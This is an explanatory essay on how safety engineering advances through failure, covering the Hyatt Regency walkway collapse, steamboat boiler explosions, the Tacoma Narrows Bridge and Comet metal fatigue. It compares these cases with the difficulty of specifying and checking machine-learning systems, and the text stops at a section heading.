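# How safety and engineering methods advance through failure, from bridges to machine learning

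## What a failure can teach, and what a learned system is

Safety engineers try to judge, before a system goes into use, how it might fail and whether the risk is acceptable. Many of their calculations, tests, margins and rules come from accidents in which something broke in a way its makers had not expected, investigators worked out why, and later designers applied the findings. The engineer Henry Petroski held that his profession learns more from such failures than from its successes. Machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from data rather than rules written by a person, now also fail in surprising ways, and it is an open question how much engineers can learn from these failures by the same method.

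### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, about a year after the hotel opened. The collapse killed 114 people (113 in the first official count). The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) traced it to the joints that held up the higher walkway.

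The walkways crossed the atrium at the second and fourth floors, one directly above the other, and hung from the roof on steel rods. In the contract drawings, each rod ran unbroken from the roof, through the fourth-floor walkway, down to the second-floor walkway. Each walkway rested on its own nuts on that rod, so the fourth-floor joints held up only the fourth-floor walkway. The steel fabricator had trouble making this and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beams and another from those beams to the walkway below. The lower walkway now hung from the upper one, so the fourth-floor joints had to hold up both.

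The figures below, from the Bureau's analysis, are in kips (one kip is a thousand pounds of force). The building code required a breaking strength of at least 1.67 times the design load.

| Fourth-floor joint | One continuous rod, as drawn | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Breaking strength expected under the code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Breaking strength the joint had, on average | about 20.5 | 18.6 |

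On the night of the collapse, the most heavily loaded joint carried about 21.4 kips, of which 18.9 was the weight of the walkways, so they had been close to falling since they were built. The original design would have held that evening's crowd, although it too had only about 60 per cent of the strength the code required.

Adding the weight of one walkway to another takes no advanced theory. The steel code of the time also called for reinforcing a beam wherever a concentrated load might buckle it, and these joints had no reinforcement. However, the joint was not among the standard details in the steel designers' manual, and the National Bureau of Standards held that nobody could be reasonably certain of its strength without a test or a validated model. But an engineer could have ordered a test. The Bureau later tested copies and found that laboratory results predicted the strength of such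 joints well enough.

*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), in which the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocation of the engineers' certificates, shows how the doubling went uncorrected. The project engineer's drawings implied to the fabricator that the engineer had already designed the joints, but he testified that he had meant the fabricator to design them. When a technician in his firm asked about the change, he replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept", though he had not done the calculations that would have shown otherwise.

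This was a failure of care, because accepted methods would have given a warning if anyone had applied them properly. A failure at the edge of knowledge is one that the accepted methods of the time did not predict even when applied correctly. The sociologist John Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that results from a well-founded belief that happens to be false. An investigator can tell the two kinds of failure apart by applying the best ordinary methods of the time to the design as it stood before the accident and checking whether they indicate a problem. The same fault can move from one category to the other, because once an investigation has produced a test for it, an engineer who skips that test and has the same accident has been careless.

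### Patches, practices and theories

A failure of either kind can lead to a patch, a practice or a theory. These are working labels for the cases that follow, and no engineering standard defines them this way. They differ in whether engineers can use the change to predict a failure that nobody has yet seen, and in whether the change comes with stated limits on where it applies.

A patch fixes an observed failure without explaining when similar ones will occur. If the hotel's builders had welded extra plates to six weak joints, that would have been a sensible patch, but it would not have helped anyone predict whether a seventh joint of another shape would fail.

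A practice is a lasting test, margin, standard or reporting duty, and it can prevent failures that the people who set it did not foresee. For example, suppose the joints had met the code's safety factor of 1.67 for the load on the original drawings, and everybody had still overlooked the change of rods. The joints would have held about 33.9 kips against an actual load of 21.4, and the walkways would very probably have stayed up. But the factor comes with no explanation of why it is enough, so an engineer who moves to a new material or a new kind of load cannot tell from the number alone whether it still is.

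A theory is an account that passes both tests. The Hyatt inquiry produced a very small one. The National Bureau of Standards broke copies of the joint and found that breaking strength rose in a straight line with the area of weld at the end of the beam. An engineer can use that line to work out the strength of an untested joint of the same type. The strengths of three specimens from the wreckage fell within or near the expected range. Because the line is based on tests of one kind of joint, it can't be used to predict the strength of other kinds.

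Engineers arrive at all of these through iterative design, in which they build something, see what goes wrong, repair it and try again. The cycle requires five conditions. Somebody has to notice the failure. Enough people and institutions have to survive it to act on it. Investigators have to be able to find the cause. The repair has to last without causing a new fault elsewhere. And the lesson has to carry over to the next design.

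The Hyatt collapse killed people underneath, but the city and the engineering profession survived it, and evidence of the cause remained in the wreckage. The Bureau's engineers weighed fallen spans, examined the broken welds under microscopes, and judged from the pattern of bent steel which joint had probably failed first. An engineer can calculate how strengthening a steel joint will affect the parts around it, and can use the same calculations for the next hotel.

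An earlier and far less harmful failure had occurred on the same site when the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of bad workmanship. The owner then paid the engineers an additional fee to check the design of the whole atrium. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals, they reported that they had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, but they had checked only the roof steel. People had noticed, survived and explained the first failure, yet the walkways that hung from that roof still went unchecked.

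### How a learned system is made

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers adjusted using data or rewards. The usual kind today is a neural network. Its input, such as the pixels of a picture or words turned into numbers, passes through many rounds of arithmetic, and the parameters are the numbers the program multiplies by and adds at each round. Changing the parameters changes the program's answers. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which examines how such systems affect safety engineering, describes single networks with millions or billions of parameters.

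Nobody sets these numbers by hand. In the simplest case, the developers gather training data: examples, each with the answer they want, such as a street scene with the label "pedestrian". They also choose a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong an answer is. Write θ for the whole list of parameters, f(x; θ) for the network's answer to an input x, and y for the label. Training searches for values of θ that make the average loss over the n examples small:

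L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce L, makes the changes, and repeats this many times. The formula contains no description of a pedestrian. The developers can specify what they want only through the examples, the labels and the choice of loss.

Training does not always require labels. A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text, and the right answers are already in the text. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number called a reward instead of a right answer, and training adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter phase that uses labelled examples or rewards to fit a pre-trained model to a particular task.

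The developers then evaluate the finished model by running it on examples that they kept out of training and counting its errors. The resulting score estimates how the model will do on more inputs of the same sort, but not on inputs of another sort. Even a model with zero loss on its training data may go wrong on new cases. Mathematical guarantees that limit the loss on new data exist, but the National Academies committee notes that they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

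### A classifier with no drawing to check

The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to be relying on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, half of bears and half of dogs, and 480 of the bears but only 20 of the dogs are standing in snow. A network that learned only "snow means bear" would label 960 of the photographs correctly, or 96 per cent. It would score about the same on photographs held back from that collection for evaluation, because the bears in those also tend to be standing in snow. At a snowy sled-dog kennel, however, it would label every dog a bear.

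The Bureau could compare the walkway joint as built with the contract drawing, and the drawing with the building code, and it found a discrepancy each time. An investigator cannot do the same for this classifier, because it has no drawing. No parameter is dedicated to recognising muzzles, so the investigator cannot find the muzzle part and see that it is broken. Every parameter has exactly the value that training gave it. The nearest thing to a specification is the set of labelled photographs, and the classifier's output matches the labels on 96 per cent of them. The developers wanted the classifier to ignore the background, but they never put that requirement into the data.

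If the accepted method is to evaluate on held-back examples, somebody could have applied it correctly and had no warning, so the failure was due to the limits of knowledge, not carelessness. The committee now recommends further tests, such as altering the backgrounds of pictures to see whether the answers change, and tools that show which regions of an image decided the answer. A developer who skips these today has less of an excuse. Adding photographs of dogs in snow and training again would be a patch, whereas these tests and tools amount to a useful practice. Even so, a tester has to suspect the background before thinking to change it, and the next shortcut may lie somewhere else.

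### What this upsets in safety engineering

Conventional safety engineering has an excellent record. In 2022 the fatality risk of commercial jet travel was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies committee equates to taking one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. To achieve such figures, engineers first list the possible harms and the severity and probability of each. They then decide how much risk is tolerable, divide it into a target for each component, specify what each component must do, build it, and check the result against the specification.

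Learned components disrupt the step where somebody writes down what a component must do. The committee holds that a learned component's training examples are its specification. This specification will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. Some learning methods do not reliably behave that way.

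The targets for components are a further difficulty, because critical subsystems commonly have to fail at a rate no higher than one in a billion. The committee compares this with 97.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, as reported in a 2019 paper. An error rate of 3 per cent is thirty million times too high. The comparison is rough, because mislabelling a benchmark picture is different from failing dangerously on the road, and newer models may do better. But no plausible improvement in accuracy would close a gap of that size, and the committee concludes that learning methods alone cannot close it. It recommends that designers expect the learned component to be wrong fairly often and build the rest of the system to allow for this. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again.

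Engineers also want to trace a fault to its source. They cannot inspect the internals of a large network for gaps, and the National Academies committee lists tracing an error to the training data that caused it as a subject for research. The committee describes such tracing as virtually impossible so far for the largest pre-trained models. This directly affects the third condition for iterative design, finding the cause.

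The committee limited itself to physical systems, such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids, and to what was known at the end of 2024. It did not focus on chatbots, but the point about specifications applies to them too, perhaps more strongly, since a model trained on a large part of the internet has no clear boundary to the situations it is meant for. In a policy paper that cites the committee's work, the New Lines Institute (2026) argues that language models' benchmark scores have risen without a matching gain in real-world reliability.

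For systems that work among things their designers did not foresee, such as a new kind of vehicle on the road, the National Academies committee makes learning from failure a design requirement. In what it calls an "outer loop", the system detects that it has met something new, and engineers collect data on it, retrain the component and adjust whatever depends on that component. The committee also wants an independent body to analyse incidents and near misses, with compulsory upgrades to systems already in use. The whole loop depends on the detector, which is itself a learned component and can detect novelty only in features that happened to vary in its training data. Developers can test it on novelties they already know about, but they have to assume that future ones will be similar, and the committee states explicitly that nobody can check that assumption before the system is in use.

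## What boiler explosions and bridge collapses taught engineers, 1830s to 1970s

American engineers spent about a century improving steam boilers through this kind of loop, and for the first twenty years nobody knew why the boilers exploded. Bridge builders had better theories, but some of their worst surprises came when they applied a theory beyond the conditions it covered.

### From exploding steamboats to a boiler code

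Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened aboard the *Washington* on the Ohio River in June 1816. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 boats blew up on the western rivers over the next three decades, and 45 elsewhere in the country.

In 1817 Philadelphia's city council asked a panel what to do about boiler explosions. The panel could not explain the explosions, but it recommended two precautions that did not depend on a theory of steam: fitting each boiler with two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and testing boilers the way gunmakers tested gun barrels. The state legislature ignored both recommendations.

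Federal money for research came only after the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis in 1830 and killed perhaps sixty people. The Treasury agreed to pay about $1,500 for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors. Several explanations were in circulation, and the experimenters tested them one at a time:

- A well-regarded steam engineer held that water entering an overheated boiler turned at once into explosively expanding steam. The experimenters injected water into a hot test boiler and the pressure fell. The more water they added, the more it fell.
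- Others thought that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. The experimenters showed that the water did not break down.
- Western rivermen believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. The experimenters raised the pressure slowly in a boiler in an abandoned quarry, and it exploded anyway.

They also found that metal with no water against it weakened as it heated and cooled. This helps to explain why most explosions happened at or near a dock, as the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi report in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994). The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fire going to save time. The water level dropped and left hot metal exposed. Crews knew that low water and explosions went together, though they didn't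 know why. The solution was the "doctor", a pump that kept working at the dock, which boat owners widely adopted in the years just before 1852.

The Institute finished reporting in 1837, but its findings spread slowly. Its report on explosions came out in only 500 copies, apart from instalments in its journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report that included long extracts from it. In 1872 a magazine writer was still refuting a theory of "explosive electricity", in an article included in *Boiler Explosions*, an online archive of old heating literature.

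Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the deaths at 151, while figures in *Invention & Technology* imply more than 180. The act required inspections but gave officials almost no way to stop a boat that failed one. A second act, in 1852, set up a federal inspection service. According to Bernhardt, this act also introduced new safety devices and reformed the corps of steamboat engineers.

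Langlois and colleagues give yearly rates for the western rivers, counting both passengers and crew. The table shows simple five-year averages of those rates.

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1828–32 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 1833–37 | 2.3 | 22 |
| 1838–42 | 1.3 | 16 |
| 1843–47 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 1848–52 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1853–57 | 0.2 | 2 |

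Steamboat travel was getting safer before any federal law regulated it. Langlois and colleagues conclude from their statistical analysis that the 1852 act had a dramatic initial effect and the 1838 act had none. They credit much of the earlier improvement to small changes by craftsmen, and suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did. But the research is unlikely to explain the gains of the 1830s if few people on the rivers had read it.

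The steamboat acts did not cover boilers in factories. In 1866 businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, whose inspectors examined the boilers it insured. The company had a financial reason to find faults early, and it could compare boilers belonging to many owners. Even so, it counted 365 boiler explosions across the United States in 1897. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state drew up boiler rules, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a model code for the whole country.

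The code's formula for the highest pressure allowed in a cylindrical boiler was, in essence:

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

Here S is the stress at which the plate breaks, t its thickness, E the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the plate's, R the radius of the boiler, and F a safety factor, which the code set at 5 for new boilers. Langlois and colleagues describe a typical western steamboat boiler as 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought iron. If its plate broke at 50,000 pounds per square inch and its seams were 56 per cent as strong as the plate, it would burst at about 333 pounds per square inch, and the code would allow a working pressure of 67.

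Everything in the formula comes from mechanics or measurement except the safety factor, F, which comes from practice. A factor of 5 allowed for bad plate, careless firing and rust (the most common cause of boiler explosions, according to Design World), but nobody had derived the number from them.

The experiments were complete about twenty years after the first deadly explosion. An effective steamboat law took another fifteen years, and a national model code for boilers on land took 62 more. The Philadelphia panel's valves and the doctor pump came before the theory. But for most of the time after 1837, much of the explanation was already in print and practice was catching up with it. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, Nancy Leveson later compared this history with that of software.

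### Why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell

Engineers had known since at least 1818 that wind could wreck suspension bridges. In 1849 Charles Ellet finished one at Wheeling, on the Ohio River, with a main span of 310 metres, then the longest in the world. A storm destroyed its deck five years later. His rival John Roebling had studied earlier wrecks and decided that such bridges needed stiffness. He used heavy decks, trusses, girders and diagonal stay cables. The deck of his Brooklyn Bridge, completed in 1883, is about one-ninetieth as deep as the main span is long.

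Later designers dropped most of this because of an advance in theory, as the philosopher Del Frate (2014), in *Failure*, recounts. When a heavy load crosses a suspension bridge, the deck sinks and the cable changes shape. Earlier calculations ignored the change of shape. Deflection theory, which Leon Moisseiff helped to develop and used for New York's Manhattan Bridge, includes it. The bending moment M, which measures how strongly the load bends the deck at a given point, is:

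M = M₀ − h·y − (H + h)·η

M₀ is the bending the load would cause if there were no cable. H is the horizontal pull in the cable from the bridge's own weight, h is the extra pull from the load, y is the sag of the cable at that point, and η is how far the deck sinks. The older theory left out the last term. On a long, heavy bridge, H is so large that the last term cancels much of the bending, and the deck does not need a deep truss.

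This was correct, and it saved a lot of steel. Moisseiff and Othmar Ammann used the formula on the George Washington Bridge of 1931, which has a span of 1,067 metres and a deck only about 1/350 as deep as the span is long. But the formula is for loads that stay still or move slowly. It has no term for a wind force that changes as the deck moves, so nobody using it could see that Roebling's trusses had also kept the deck from twisting.

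The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 with a main span of 853 metres. It had the same ratio of depth to span as the George Washington Bridge, but its design was much bolder in other ways. According to figures in *The 30 year failure cycle*, by the forensic engineer Sean Brady, its deck weighed less than a fifth as much per foot, and the bridge was less than half as wide for its length. Its designers expected it to withstand winds of 160 kilometres an hour, but that November it twisted apart in a wind of 68 kilometres an hour.

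The cause was flutter, which a simple model can show. Suppose the deck twists slightly. This alters the flow of air around it, and with some deck shapes the altered flow pushes the deck further in the direction it is already turning. The wind then adds a little energy with every swing. Friction in the structure takes energy out, which engineers call damping. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce the problem to one equation, which can be written for the angle of twist θ as:

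θ″ + (b − a₁)·θ′ + ω²·θ = 0

θ′ is the speed of twisting and θ″ its rate of change, ω is set by the bridge's stiffness and mass, b is the structure's damping, and a₁ is the push from the wind for each unit of twisting speed. a₁ depends on the wind speed. When the deck oscillates, the size of its swings changes in proportion to e^(kt), where t is time and k = (a₁ − b)/2. If a₁ is smaller than b, the swings die away. Once the wind is strong enough for a₁ to exceed b, the net damping is negative and the swings grow exponentially. For example, if a₁ exceeds b by 0.04 per second, they double in size about every 35 seconds. The Tacoma deck took around five seconds over each twist, so that would be seven twists. Other forces eventually slow the growth, but by then the bridge may be breaking.

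Many physics textbooks instead blamed resonance, in which an outside force arrives in a regular rhythm that matches the structure's own. The force was usually attributed to vortices, the swirls of air that peel off a deck in a steady wind. In 1991 the engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan pointed out that at that day's wind speed the vortices would have come about once a second, roughly five times too fast to match the twisting. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* adds that Bernard Feldman, writing in 2003, also found no sign of resonance as the wind speed varied. The distinction matters to a designer because a resonant motion is worst near one wind speed and can fade in a stronger wind, whereas in the simple flutter model the motion feeds itself above a threshold wind speed.

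The official investigation of the Tacoma Narrows collapse found that Moisseiff had followed accepted practice, so the failure reflected the limits of what engineers knew. There had been warnings, though. The Golden Gate Bridge had rippled in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge had oscillated dangerously. Engineers were already adding cables to steady unstable decks, but they could not agree on where the cables should go (Petroski, American Scientist, 2004).

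After the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, engineers gave its replacement stiffening trusses and began to test new designs in wind tunnels. The trusses worked, but a deck does not have to be deep to be stable in wind. The Severn Bridge in Britain, which opened in 1966, is nearly as slender as the first Tacoma bridge and has survived much stronger winds because its deck is a streamlined steel box.

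In 1971, 31 years after the Tacoma collapse, Scanlan and John Tomko published a method for predicting flutter. They set short models of bridge decks moving in a wind tunnel and measured how the motion changed the forces on them. They expressed the results as "flutter derivatives", coefficients that depend on the deck's shape and the wind speed. One of these plays the same role as a₁. The wind damps the deck's twisting when this coefficient is negative and amplifies it when the coefficient is positive. It stayed negative for a wing shape but turned positive for a deck like Tacoma's. Engineers can use the coefficients to estimate the wind speed at which an unbuilt bridge would start to flutter. The method applies to small motions and to the shape tested, so it meets both conditions for a theory.

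### Does a major bridge fail every thirty years?

Petroski cited Tacoma as a prime example of his view that failure teaches more than success. In a lecture reported in Northwestern Engineering's *Success and Failure in Engineering*, he asked the audience to imagine that the *Titanic* had missed its iceberg. Each safe crossing would have strengthened the belief that the ship was unsinkable, and competitors would have copied the design with bigger ships and fewer lifeboats. He argued that after a design succeeds many times, engineers trim its safety margins until someone trims them too much.

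In 1977, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents and picked out a series of bridge failures. They argued that in these cases designers had stretched an established type of bridge until a minor factor became a major one.

| Year | Bridge | Type | The factor that grew in importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | Sideways buckling of the beams |
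| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of members in compression |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, US | Suspension | Wind on a moving deck |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Small distortions and welding stresses that made plates buckle |

The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker offered this more as a talking point than a serious finding. They suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, so that designers kept using a method after forgetting its limits. The Dee Bridge shows how past success can replace analysis. The government inspector who passed it in 1846 disliked the design, and virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges were standing.

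However, the series is weak evidence for a cycle. It has only four gaps, and Sibly was looking for one particular kind of failure. Even if the 143 accidents were spread over a century and a half, he had nearly one a year to choose from. Ellet's bridge at Wheeling was a record-breaking span of an established type, and wind brought it down. It would have been a reasonable choice, but it failed only seven years after the Dee bridge.

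Some of the chosen cases don't fit the explanation very well either. Engineers had already built spans as long as any in the Tay Bridge, and the president of the court of inquiry called the bridge badly designed, badly built and badly maintained. At Quebec, the chief consulting engineer never visited the construction site. These look at least partly like failures of care. In *Analysis of Structural Failures*, published in the same volume of the same journal, Blockley (1977) studied 23 major accidents and found that human error of some kind was the main cause.

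The pattern has also had one real test. In 1993 Petroski used it to suggest that a major bridge would fail around 2000, most likely a cable-stayed bridge, whose cables run straight from the towers to the deck. Designers were making these bridges longer than before, and the cables had begun to shake unexpectedly. By 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed, and Petroski instead proposed two footbridges as the predicted failures, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London. Both had swayed so badly that the authorities closed them within days of opening.

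The mechanism fit the forecast well. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, which designers had always ignored. When the deck began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. But neither bridge collapsed, so Petroski had relaxed the definition of a failure after seeing the result. He did not count the 2007 collapse of a Minneapolis bridge, because its steel connecting plates were simply too thin, but a writer for Discover suggested that it was the predicted disaster, seven years late. If either event can count as a success for the forecast, the forecast can hardly fail. Petroski named 2030 as the next test, but it will be a test only if someone decides beforehand what would count as a failure.

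The evidence supports the explanation better than the timing. The designers at Tacoma and on the footbridges did leave out a force that had been harmless at a smaller scale. *Failed Bridges* (The Happy Pontist, 2010) quotes a similar judgement from the engineer Joachim Scheer, who surveyed bridge failures and found hardly any that more detailed calculation would have prevented. In the others, either nobody had thought of the danger or somebody had been plainly reckless.

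### Learning without a disaster

Del Frate thinks Petroski's thesis combines two different claims, and he accepts only part of it. One claim is that individual engineers or organisations that study past failures will fail less often than others with similar goals and the same technical knowledge. Roebling and Ellet are an example, though two people are weak evidence. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested the claim in 2010 on organisations that launch rockets into orbit, where success and failure are fairly easy to tell apart. They found that these organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and mostly from big, visible failures.

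Madsen and Desai give an example of why the size of a failure matters. In 2002 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged a metal part. The mission went well, so NASA counted it as a success and did not hurry the investigation. A few months later, foam from the same area struck *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return. NASA could have learned nearly the same thing from both events, but it made major changes only after the one that killed the crew. Madsen and Desai acknowledge that rocketry is an unusual industry, so their result may not hold elsewhere.

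Engineers can also draw the wrong lesson from a failure. In the late 1940s the engineers developing the Sapphire jet engine fitted a heavier compressor drum and strengthened the main shaft to drive it. The shaft broke in testing, so they made it thicker, and it broke again. The shaft's stiffness was creating the shock loads that broke it, and thickening the shaft made it stiffer. They solved the problem by making the shaft thinner, so that it could twist like a spring.

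A correct lesson does not always last. In 1763 the Royal Navy found that iron nails dissolve in seawater when they touch copper. In 1962 a part came loose in a submarine because somebody had attached a copper plate with steel bolts.

Del Frate is much less convinced by Petroski's other claim, that failures add more than successes to a whole field's knowledge. Petroski tends to follow record holders, such as the longest bridge of each period, and to explain each new record by an earlier failure. That leaves out designs that competed on other measures, and changes outside engineering. For instance, the growth of car traffic in the 1920s favored suspension bridges, which carry light, spread-out traffic better than heavy trains.

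The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti studied advances that don't fit Petroski's account. In one, designers learned from a period of competition between solutions that mostly worked. In the early 1930s, some of the fastest aircraft still had fixed wheels. Jack Northrop enclosed his in streamlined covers, which suited his wings and sold well, while other designers tried wheels that folded away. As engines grew more powerful, drag from fixed wheels limited speed more, and engineers made folding mechanisms more reliable. By the end of the decade, folding wheels were standard on fast aircraft.

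The propeller research Vincenti describes is an even clearer case. Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford, systematically varying features such as blade pitch and width. Designers at the time had no theory good enough for choosing a propeller to suit a given aircraft, so Durand and Lesley measured thrust and efficiency across the whole range and published the results as design data. They did not need a crash to know what to investigate, and an inefficient model wasted only the work of making and testing it.

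## Metal fatigue in aircraft since 1954, and the limits of foresight

De Havilland, the British company that made the first jet airliner, the Comet, also tried to learn from tests rather than accidents. It tested the Comet's cabin well beyond what any country required. Two Comets still broke up in the air in early 1954, at least one of them because of metal fatigue. Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads that are each too small to break the part. Engineers have since studied it more closely than almost any other kind of mechanical failure, but it has continued to cause failures they did not expect.

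### What the Comet's makers thought they had shown

The Comet entered passenger service on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold in more pressure. In normal flight, the pressure inside exceeded the pressure outside by 8.25 pounds per square inch (P), about 50 per cent more than usual. British rules required a cabin to withstand a third more than P without permanent damage, and allowed the metal to reach its breaking strength at 2P. De Havilland designed for 2.5P and tested two sections of cabin to 2P.

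The company expected this test to cover fatigue as well as strength. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness rules, and other experts believed the same. They thought that a cabin that was undamaged at 2P would not wear out from repeated pressurising to P.

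From mid-1952 engineers began to doubt this. In June 1953 the Board proposed that a cabin should also withstand 15,000 applications of a pressure somewhat above P. The next month de Havilland began repeatedly pressurising one of its old test sections to P. By September the section had withstood about 18,000 applications, and then its skin failed at the corner of a window. The company took the result as proof of an ample margin, because it was aiming for a life of 10,000 pressurised flights and no Comet had made more than about 800 by that summer.

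On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up on its way from Rome to London and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services while a committee looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire the most likely and recommended a long list of modifications, but its only measures against fatigue concerned the wings. De Havilland's designers believed that the 18,000 loadings had ruled out fatigue failure in the cabin. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation but recommended that flights resume, and they did on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples, killing 21.

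### The water tank at Farnborough

Within ten days Arnold Hall, director of the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, ordered a repeated-pressure test of a complete cabin. His engineers enclosed the cabin of G-ALYU, a Comet that had already been in service, in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. They also bent the wings up and down to imitate gusts. Water barely compresses, so a cabin filled with it would tear without exploding. With air inside, the cabin would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb, probably destroying the evidence of where the failure began.

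The cabin failed after the equivalent of 1,830 flights in the tank, on top of 1,230 in the air. The tear started at the corner of a window. Algae in the water had stained the crack's surface, which showed that it had been open for several pressurisations before it suddenly spread.

| Cabin | Pressurised flights or test cycles before failure | Earlier test to 2P? |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | about 18,000 | Yes |
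| G-ALYU, in the tank | 3,060 | No |
| G-ALYP, near Elba | 1,290 | No |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 900 | No |

*De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, attributes much of the gap between the first cabin and the others to the earlier 2P test. The Comet's windows were squarish, and stress in the skin concentrated around their corners. De Havilland had calculated only an average stress there, because it trusted tests more than finer calculations. At 2P the metal at the corners stretched permanently. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the corners, so later pressurisations put them under less tension. De Havilland then measured fatigue on a specimen that the strength test had made more resistant to it.

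The differences among the other three cabins are less surprising. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report puts the spread in fatigue life among structures built to the same drawings at 9 to 1 or more when stresses are high. One Farnborough engineer estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service, because the tank left out vibration and other loads. If 2,500 was the middle of a ninefold range, with the weakest cabins lasting a third as long and the strongest three times as long, the range would run from about 830 to 7,500 flights and include both lost aircraft. But a single test cannot show where in the range a specimen lies, and de Havilland had also tested only one.

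The Farnborough engineers then looked for confirmation in the wreckage. They took wooden models of the Comet, designed to break where they suspected the real one had, released them from a balloon, and noted where the pieces fell. According to the FAA, they used the results to choose a new search area off Elba. Within hours, searchers had found a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows for a radio direction finder, and it showed clear signs of fatigue. The Naples wreck lay too deep for a proper salvage. Hansard (1955) records that the British government told Parliament the court could not give a definite cause for that crash, but thought it at least possible that the cause was the same.

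The court concluded that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice. In 1956 British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. This requirement is a practice in the sense used earlier. The test would have exposed the Comet's weakness, but a designer cannot use it to calculate how long a new cabin will last.

### How fast a crack grows

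A way to calculate crack growth came in the early 1960s, when the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues related the growth of a crack to the stress around its tip. Their formula, the Paris law, is:

da/dN = C·(ΔK)^m, where ΔK = Y·Δσ·√(πa)

Here a is the length of the crack (or half its length, if both ends are growing), N is the number of load cycles, and da/dN is how much the crack grows in each cycle. Δσ is the stress range, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. Y depends on the shape of the part and the crack. ΔK combines Δσ, Y and a into a measure of how severely each cycle strains the metal at the crack's tip. C and m are constants that engineers measure by growing cracks in samples of the alloy.

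For an airliner's cabin, one flight is roughly one cycle. To find how many cycles a crack takes to grow from length a₀ to a₁, an engineer adds up the growth over all the lengths in between. When m is 3, the answer is:

N = 2 / [C·(Y·Δσ·√π)³] · (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁)

With illustrative values of C = 10⁻¹⁰, Y = 1 and Δσ = 80 megapascals, and lengths in metres, a crack takes about 152,000 cycles to grow from 1 millimetre to 10. Doubling the stress range divides the life by 2³, or eight, leaving about 19,000 cycles. Even a stress 26 per cent higher than the designer believed would halve the life, so misjudging the stress at a window corner can greatly shorten it.

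The crack also grows faster as it lengthens. In the first example, growing from 1 millimetre to 2 takes about 65,000 cycles, while growing from 9 to 10 takes about 3,800. An inspector who can detect a crack only once it reaches 9 millimetres therefore has far fewer chances to catch it than one who can detect it at 1 millimetre.

The Paris law is a theory in the sense used earlier, and engineers know roughly where it stops working. It does not cover how a crack first forms, how very short cracks grow, or the final rapid tearing. Its constants can also change in surroundings such as salt water. In this form, the law does not account for interactions between cracks.

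### Safe life, fail safe and damage tolerance

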